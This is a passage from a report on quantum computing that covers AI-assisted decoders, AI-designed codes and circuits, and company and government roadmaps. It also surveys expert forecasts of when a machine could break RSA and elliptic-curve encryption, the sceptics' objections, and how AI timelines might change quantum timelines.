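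AlphaQubit took about 24 microseconds per round, far too long for a superconducting chip that produces new data every microsecond. *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster successor, AlphaQubit 2. In simulations with a physical error rate of 0.15%, it reached a logical error rate of 7.3 × 10^-11 per round at distance 23. A smaller version takes under a microsecond per round up to distance 11 in the surface code and distance 9 in the colour code. At distance 11 it makes about twice as many errors as the full version.

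Gidney's factoring machine needs a code distance of 25. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) presents a neural decoder that is fast enough for that distance on one AI chip, but it was trained only up to distance 7, so its accuracy on large codes is unknown. Decoders must also return each result quickly. AlphaQubit 2 can keep up with the data but still return its result up to 500 microseconds late, while Gidney allows 10 microseconds for the machine to react. If a program had to wait 500 microseconds after each of 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, the waits would add up to 38 days. Atom and ion machines give decoders more time because each round takes about a millisecond or more, and even the full version of AlphaQubit 2 can keep up with them.

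AI can also reduce the number of errors that occur. A quantum processor depends on many settings, such as the strength and frequency of its control pulses, and the best values drift over time. Engineers normally stop the computation to readjust them, which would be impractical for one that runs for days. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), from Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind, describes a program that learns from the error-correction checks. It makes small random changes to more than a thousand settings, counts how often the checks detect an error, and moves the settings towards the values that gave the fewest errors.

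After experts had tuned Google's Willow chip as well as they could, this method lowered the logical error rate by about another 20%. When the team deliberately made some settings drift, the error rate was on average 24% lower than with fixed settings, or 31% lower if the program also adjusted the decoder. These gains should grow with the size of the code. Under the surface code's scaling rule, a 20% reduction in logical errors at distance 5 corresponds to a physical error rate about 7% lower, which would remove about 60% of logical errors at distance 25.

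The tests used many short runs, so a bad choice of settings spoiled only one run. In a long program, trying out settings would add errors to the calculation itself, but the team's simulations suggest that the method would still be worthwhile.

### AI-designed codes and circuits

AI agents are well suited to designing codes and circuits because a digital program can check each proposal. Cain and colleagues used a search assisted by a language model to find the memory codes in their smallest neutral-atom designs. The largest of these codes stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 data qubits. Another AI system, *OmniQEC* (2026), found codes that outperform two standard qLDPC codes when limited to 98 and 240 physical qubits.

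The circuits that operate on these codes are harder to design, because one fault can spread into several errors. Lahiri and Marquardt (2026), in *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*, have a language model write a short program that builds a circuit. A verifier then checks every combination of faults that the code should survive, and the model revises its program based on the results. This produced fault-tolerant circuits for preparing logical qubits, performing gates and moving data between codes. The method covers only Clifford circuits, but *Symmetry and AI-assisted discovery of magic-state factories* (2026) applies a similar approach to the factories needed for non-Clifford gates.

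The best-measured gain is in the program for breaking elliptic-curve keys. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents worked on the program's main bottleneck, adding two points on the curve. The score is the number of logical qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates, and lower is better.

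| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,715 | 3.96 million | 10.75 billion |
| Best by 26 July 2026 | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion |
| Adapted for the full algorithm | 1,162 | 1.68 million | 1.96 billion |
| Later entry | 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.26 billion |

The July circuit cut the score by 86%, but from a starting point far behind the best existing work. The secret circuit that Babbush and colleagues described scores 2.99 billion, twice as much as the July circuit. This comparison overstates the July circuit's advantage, because the competition supplied one of the two points as ordinary data, whereas the full algorithm needs it in superposition. When adapted to meet that requirement, the July circuit scores about a third lower than Google's. The score also does not account for how many gates can run at the same time, so the saving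 in running time could be larger or smaller than the reduction in score. Long and colleagues conclude that the agents complemented human judgment, so AI deserves only part of the credit.

### How much time AI could save

These results came quickly because computers could test the proposals, or because the processor already existed. Building a larger machine is slower. For neutral atoms, Cain and colleagues note that experimenters have made arrays of 360,000 light traps, but without atoms, and that accurate two-qubit gates have so far worked only in regions of a few hundred atoms. The laser for these gates does useful work only 0.1% of the time, so sweeping its beam across the array could in principle serve a thousand times as many atoms. An AI system might propose such a design, but engineers would still have to build it and find out what goes wrong.

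The same is true of superconducting chips. Spiropulu and Neven report that AI already helps to inspect wafers, and that Google is exploring models that predict a chip's performance from its design. Such models need measurements from many finished chips. Physicists also still debate the origin of tiny material defects that cause some errors, so simulation cannot yet replace experiment.

Amdahl's law gives a rough limit on how much time faster design can save. If building and testing take half the time needed to reach a useful machine, instant design would cut the total by half. If they take 80%, it would save only 20%. But AI can also reduce how much engineers have to build, which is probably how it could save the most time. An error-correcting code that needs a tenth as many qubits could save years of scaling up, if the hardware can supply the connections the code requires.

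AI also improves the digital methods that compete with quantum computers. Neural networks already guide one of the Monte Carlo methods that chemists have used on FeMoco, and *QSim-Arena* cites agents that run tensor-network simulations of quantum systems. Digital methods were improving quickly even without such help. *Quantum Technologies* (2026) describes digital simulations that reproduced IBM's 127-qubit magnet experiment to within 0.01, often in minutes or hours on ordinary processors. AI has also helped to clarify where quantum advantages can exist. Swayne (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that an AI-assisted proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture showed that a quantum algorithm can read its input exponentially fewer times than a digital one only if the problem has structure.

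For factoring, no known digital method comes close to the quantum one, so nearly every improvement to quantum computers brings a useful machine nearer. In chemistry, improvements to quantum and digital methods can cancel out. If AI halves both the quantum runtime and the cost of the digital calculation, the break-even price doesn't change. The digital improvement is also useful immediately, on computers chemists already have.

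## Forecasts, roadmaps and how earlier ones fared

Several companies promise a fault-tolerant quantum computer by 2030, and most forecasts that give a date put the first code-breaking machine between 2029 and the early 2040s. Earlier roadmaps have a mixed record. IBM built chips with as many qubits as it had promised, then changed its plans because extra qubits did not make the chips much more useful. Hardly anyone has forecast when a quantum computer will do useful work more cheaply than a digital one.

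### Four different milestones

Forecasts of when quantum computers will "arrive" can refer to very different events. The easiest to achieve is a fault-tolerant machine with perhaps a hundred logical qubits. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. Doing some useful job more cheaply than digital hardware could come before or after breaking such a key, since it depends on prices as well as machine size. Beating digital computers on price across much of commercial computing would be far harder, because quantum algorithms offer at most a quadratic speedup for most of that work.

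Company roadmaps are mainly about fault tolerance, and most outside forecasts are about codebreaking. Price appears in almost none of them.

### What the companies promise

IBM has published the most detailed schedule. The Quantum Insider's *Engineering Fault Tolerance* (2025) lists one step per year. Loon, the chip for 2025, links distant qubits. Kookaburra, due in 2026, combines a quantum memory with a unit that computes on logical qubits, and Cockatoo is meant to entangle such modules in 2027. Starling should use magic states across several modules in 2028 and reach full size in 2029. IBM promises a larger machine, Blue Jay, for 2033 or later.

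| Company | Promised machine | Promised for | Roadmap of |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Starling) | 200 logical qubits, 100 million gates | 2029 | 2025 |
| IBM (Blue Jay) | 2,000 logical qubits, 1 billion gates | 2033 or later | 2025 |
| Google | Useful error-corrected computer, about 1 million physical qubits | 2029 | 2021 |
| Quantinuum (Apollo) | Hundreds of logical qubits | 2029 | 2024 |
| IonQ | 40,000 to 80,000 logical qubits, 2 million physical | 2030 | 2025 |
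| PsiQuantum | About 1 million physical qubits, encoded in light | End of 2027 | 2024 |
| QuEra | 100 logical qubits, over 10,000 atoms | 2026 | 2024 |

Starling would run enough gates to break an elliptic-curve key but would have only a sixth of the logical qubits needed. Blue Jay would have enough qubits for both that key and a 2,048-bit RSA key. Its billion gates would easily be enough for the elliptic-curve program. They would be enough for one run of Gidney's RSA program, which uses about 700 million Toffoli gates, only if IBM is counting Toffoli gates rather than the simpler gates that make them up. On IBM's schedule, a code-breaking machine would therefore arrive in 2033 at the earliest.

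IonQ's promise of two million qubits by 2030 is the boldest. It would be a 20,000-fold increase in about four years over the largest ion-trap machine that Proctor and colleagues tested, which has 98 qubits. In late 2025, in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, Aaronson took the 2028 and 2029 targets of Google, Quantinuum, QuEra and PsiQuantum more seriously than before, because several kinds of hardware had brought two-qubit error rates below 0.1%. In the same post, he accused IonQ of misrepresenting to governments what quantum computers will be good for.

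### What government reviewers expect

The US defence research agency DARPA sets a more demanding test in its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which aims to determine whether anyone can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose computational value exceeds its cost. A company can receive up to $1 million to describe a design, then up to $15 million to write a development plan. In the last stage, it can receive up to $300 million to work with government experts on checking that the machine can be built and would work.

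By 8 October 2026, six companies were in the last stage: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft and PsiQuantum. The stages do not rank the companies. Microsoft and PsiQuantum had a head start because they came through an earlier pilot programme, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection*. Google joined in September 2025 and is still in the first stage. Quantinuum is in the middle stage, despite its record results in error correction.

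DARPA considers it "more likely than not" that at least one company will succeed by 2033, because the companies face different obstacles. This can be true even if each company is individually likely to fail. If the six finalists had independent chances, 11% each would be enough to make at least one success more likely than not. With all 15 active companies, each would need only about 4.5%. The chances are not fully independent, however, since every design needs fast decoding and a useful program to run.

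DARPA's test comes closest to a forecast of economic usefulness, but it doesn't compare prices with digital computing. A machine could pass by producing results worth more than it cost, even if a digital computer could produce the same results for less. The consultancy Forrester uses a looser standard in *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely*, defining practical utility as commercially meaningful results, which it considers feasible within five years. That definition also leaves out what the same results would cost on digital hardware.

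The US Department of Energy is running a contest for fault-tolerant systems in 2028 with logical qubits "in the low hundreds", which it wants to use for chemistry, materials science, plasma physics and high-energy physics. In June the department was asking for 150 to 250 logical qubits, according to Washington Technology's *Energy unveils plan to create scientifically-relevant quantum computer* (2026). Quantum Computing Report adds a target of 100,000 resource-intensive logical operations with an error rate of 10^-8. By September the minimum was 100 logical qubits, according to Ivezic's *DOE $215M Q Competition* (2026).

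Even the June target would allow a program only about 1/900 the length of the 90-million-gate program for elliptic curves. The contest offers American firms that reach its milestones up to $215 million in total (Graham (2026), in *Energy launches quantum computer development competition*), less than DARPA can award to one finalist. The department has named eight scientific problems for judging the machines but has not published benchmarks, according to Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications*. A company could therefore meet the target without showing that its machine is faster or cheaper than a digital computer.

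### When a machine might break encryption

In the longest-running expert survey, Mosca and Piani (2026) asked 26 experts how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number within 24 hours. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, produced for the Global Risk Institute in Canada, gives average estimates of 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen. The averages are ranges because the experts chose among broad bands of probability. The lower figure uses the low end of each band, and the higher figure uses the high end.

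The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (2023) gives a high average for ten years of 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023. The institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) gives 34%, and the latest survey gives 49%. Part of the rise occurs because each year's ten-year window ends a year later. In the latest survey, the high average rises by about four points per year between the ten- and fifteen-year marks, so the later end date accounts for roughly four of the 15 points added since the 2024 report.

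In a review with the same title as the report, Ivezic (2026) warns that two or three people changing their minds could produce a headline. The effect is probably smaller, since one person moving up from the middle band (30% to 70%) raises the low average by 40/26, or about 1.5 points. A more serious problem is that the panel shrank from 32 people to 26, so part of the jump may come from who answered. No respondent was based in China, and few worked for companies building the machines. The survey also closed before the 2026 designs for much smaller code-breaking machines appeared.

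Other forecasts come from individuals, companies and agencies. In April, the cryptographer Bernstein (2026) recalled a forecast made in 2023 for the US Federal Reserve. Project Eleven (2026), a company concerned with the quantum threat to cryptocurrencies, published a model in May. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) studies the same threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum. Ivezic's review also cites the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency.

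| Forecaster | Date for a code-breaking machine |
|---|---|
| Bernstein, in 2023 | Even odds by 2029 in secret, by 2032 in public |
| Project Eleven | 2033, with scenarios from 2030 to 2042 |
| *Quantum Horizon* | 2035 as an optimistic date |
| BSI | Within 15 years, possibly 10 |
| Mosca and Piani's experts | 28% to 49% within 10 years, 51% to 70% within 15 |

(Proctor and colleagues' range of 2050 to 2070 extends a trend in machines without error correction, so it doesn't belong in this comparison.)

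The earliest date with prominent backing is 2029. In *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* (29 April 2026), Aaronson wrote that some of the most reputable people in quantum hardware and error correction now think a code-breaking machine ought to be possible by around then. He trusts their judgment on hardware but does not vouch for the date ("I'm not a timing guy"). The claim is second-hand and its sources are unnamed, but it carries some weight because Aaronson has spent two decades criticising exaggerated claims about quantum computers.

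A quantum computer built in secret could come earlier than a public one. Most of the 22 experts who answered a question about covert research thought such research could shift the timeline by two years or more, according to Ivezic's review. Aaronson expects researchers to stop at some point publishing detailed estimates for codebreaking, which would make public forecasts less reliable.

Governments are setting or proposing deadlines for replacing encryption that quantum computers could break, even though there is no agreement on when they will be able to break it. The European Union wants operators of critical infrastructure to finish by the end of 2030, and Canada wants its government's high-priority systems done by the end of 2031. In the United States, draft guidance from the standards agency NIST in 2024 would rule out RSA and elliptic-curve encryption after 2035.

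These deadlines come well before many of the forecast dates because attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. Mosca's rule is that data is at risk if the time it must stay secret plus the time needed to change the encryption exceeds the time until a code-breaking machine exists. Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for ten years and new encryption takes five years to install. The records are safe only if no such machine appears within fifteen years, and the surveyed experts put the chance of one appearing in that time at 51% to 70%.

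### The sceptics

Some scientists doubt that a code-breaking quantum computer will ever work. Aaronson reports that the computer scientist Leonid Levin still considers the field a hoax and that no experiment has changed his mind. Levin's published objection is that quantum computing relies on amplitudes far smaller than any that physicists have tested. An even superposition of 1,400 qubits has amplitudes of about 10^-211. In the 98-qubit sampling experiment on Quantinuum's Helios, typical amplitudes were about 10^-15, and the machine still behaved roughly as theory predicts. That is evidence against Levin's objection, though 10^-15 is still far larger than 10^-211. Most physicists expect no problems at amplitudes between these two values, because in quantum theory the errors of individual gates add up, however small the amplitudes become.

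The mathematician Gil Kalai objects for a different reason. He argues that noise in real devices will prevent error correction from working on a large scale. Google's and Quantinuum's results, in which larger codes had fewer errors, count against this. But Gidney cautions, in a comment on Aaronson's 2025 post, that present experiments could easily have missed a rare and unexpected kind of error.

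Google has already encountered an error floor in a simple code that corrects only one type of error. The error rate stopped falling at about one in a million, which the researchers attributed to high-energy events such as cosmic rays. A change to the chip lowered the floor to about one in ten billion. The surface code in the same study failed about once in a thousand rounds, so its ordinary errors were too frequent for either floor to be detected.

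Gidney plans to declare victory over Kalai when a logical Clifford gate fails only about once in 10^12 operations, and puts the chance that some group will achieve this before 2030 at more than 90%. In October 2026, the failure rate of Quantinuum's best two-qubit logical gate was about 70 million times higher. If each step up in code size kept cutting errors by a factor of 12, as in Quantinuum's storage tests, seven or eight more steps would reach Gidney's threshold.

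Other sceptics accept the physics but doubt the dates. In April the security specialist Schneier (2026) welcomed Google's decision to move to quantum-resistant encryption by 2029, but did not expect a useful quantum computer "anywhere near that year". Schneier supports the move because organisations should be able to replace their encryption quickly whatever the threat. Support for an early deadline is therefore weak evidence that the supporter expects an early machine.

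### How earlier roadmaps turned out

An extrapolation from a company's roadmap can fail even if the company meets the roadmap. Choi and colleagues started from IBM's 127-qubit chip of 2021 and its plans for 433 qubits in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023, both of which IBM met on time. Assuming the same rate of growth, they expected 40,000 physical qubits in 2026 or 2027, enough for about 40 logical qubits. IBM's Nighthawk chip of 2026 has 120 physical qubits, slightly fewer than the 2021 chip and about 1/330 of the number they expected.

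The trend ended because IBM stopped trying to continue it. Without error correction, extra qubits soon stop helping unless gates also fail less often. In December 2023, alongside its 1,121-qubit chip, IBM released Heron, a 133-qubit chip with much lower error rates, and its later machines followed Heron's approach.

IBM then began to set its roadmap targets in numbers of gates. It promised circuits with 5,000 gates for 2024 and announced in November of that year that it had run them. Its target for 2028 is 15,000 gates on up to 1,080 qubits. The output of these circuits can be quite noisy, so the targets are much easier to meet than 15,000 gates without an error would be.

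IBM also dropped its 2022 roadmap's target of a 4,158-qubit system, called Kookaburra, for 2025. It now uses that name for the fault-tolerant module due in 2026. Abandoning the larger system was probably good engineering, but anyone who had planned around its size would have been wrong.

In its January 2024 roadmap for neutral-atom computers, QuEra promised 10 logical qubits that year, 30 in 2025 and 100 in 2026, the last from more than 10,000 atoms. The field has nearly kept to that schedule in number of logical qubits, with 96 in the largest neutral-atom experiment. But the largest fault-tolerant experiments used no more than about 500 atoms, so the logical qubits are much less well protected from errors than the roadmap implied. QuEra's hardware also did not overtake digital computers at factoring in 2026, the date that Mejia and colleagues' calculator gave based on the company's plans.

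Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In a 2023 talk, Bernstein warned against ignoring advances in algorithms, and estimates of the qubits needed have since fallen sharply. If IBM had built a machine with 40,000 physical qubits in 2026, it would have had 500 times too few to break RSA by the 2019 estimate, but more than Pappalardo and colleagues' cat-qubit design uses. Progress towards codebreaking has therefore been faster than the hardware alone suggests.

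IBM's record gives its next steps some credibility, but its 433-qubit chip was a larger version of something it had already built. Starling needs linked modules, qLDPC codes, fast decoding and a steady supply of magic states to work together, and no company has yet met a target of that kind.

### If AI moves first

Most current AI forecasts give earlier dates than the quantum roadmaps. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The group gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. IBM plans to finish its Starling quantum computer in 2029 and its successor, Blue Jay, no earlier than 2033.

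If these AI forecasts are right, quantum computers will have contributed almost nothing to AI progress, and AI will affect quantum computing more than quantum computing affects AI. Suppose that people alone would build a code-breaking machine by the start of 2033, and that from the start of 2028 AI does all the design work instantly. If building and testing take half of the remaining five years, the machine arrives in mid-2030. If they take 80%, it arrives at the start of 2032. Faster building, or designs that need less hardware, could bring the date forward further. An arrival in 2030 would leave no margin before the European deadline for critical infrastructure. The date when quantum computers become cheaper than digital ones for chemistry could move earlier or later, because AI would improve the digital methods too.

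If AI progresses much more slowly, quantum computers will have more time to contribute. If AI that can replace top researchers arrives only around 2040, machines of Blue Jay's size might by then have spent several years producing data on molecules and materials, and AI models could have learned from it. But the machines would still be far too small to train a language model. Even at one gate per token, a program of a billion gates could process only 1/17,000 of the text used to train Trinity Large. Aaronson expects modest benefits for machine learning eventually, but thinks it will probably be a while before they matter in practice.
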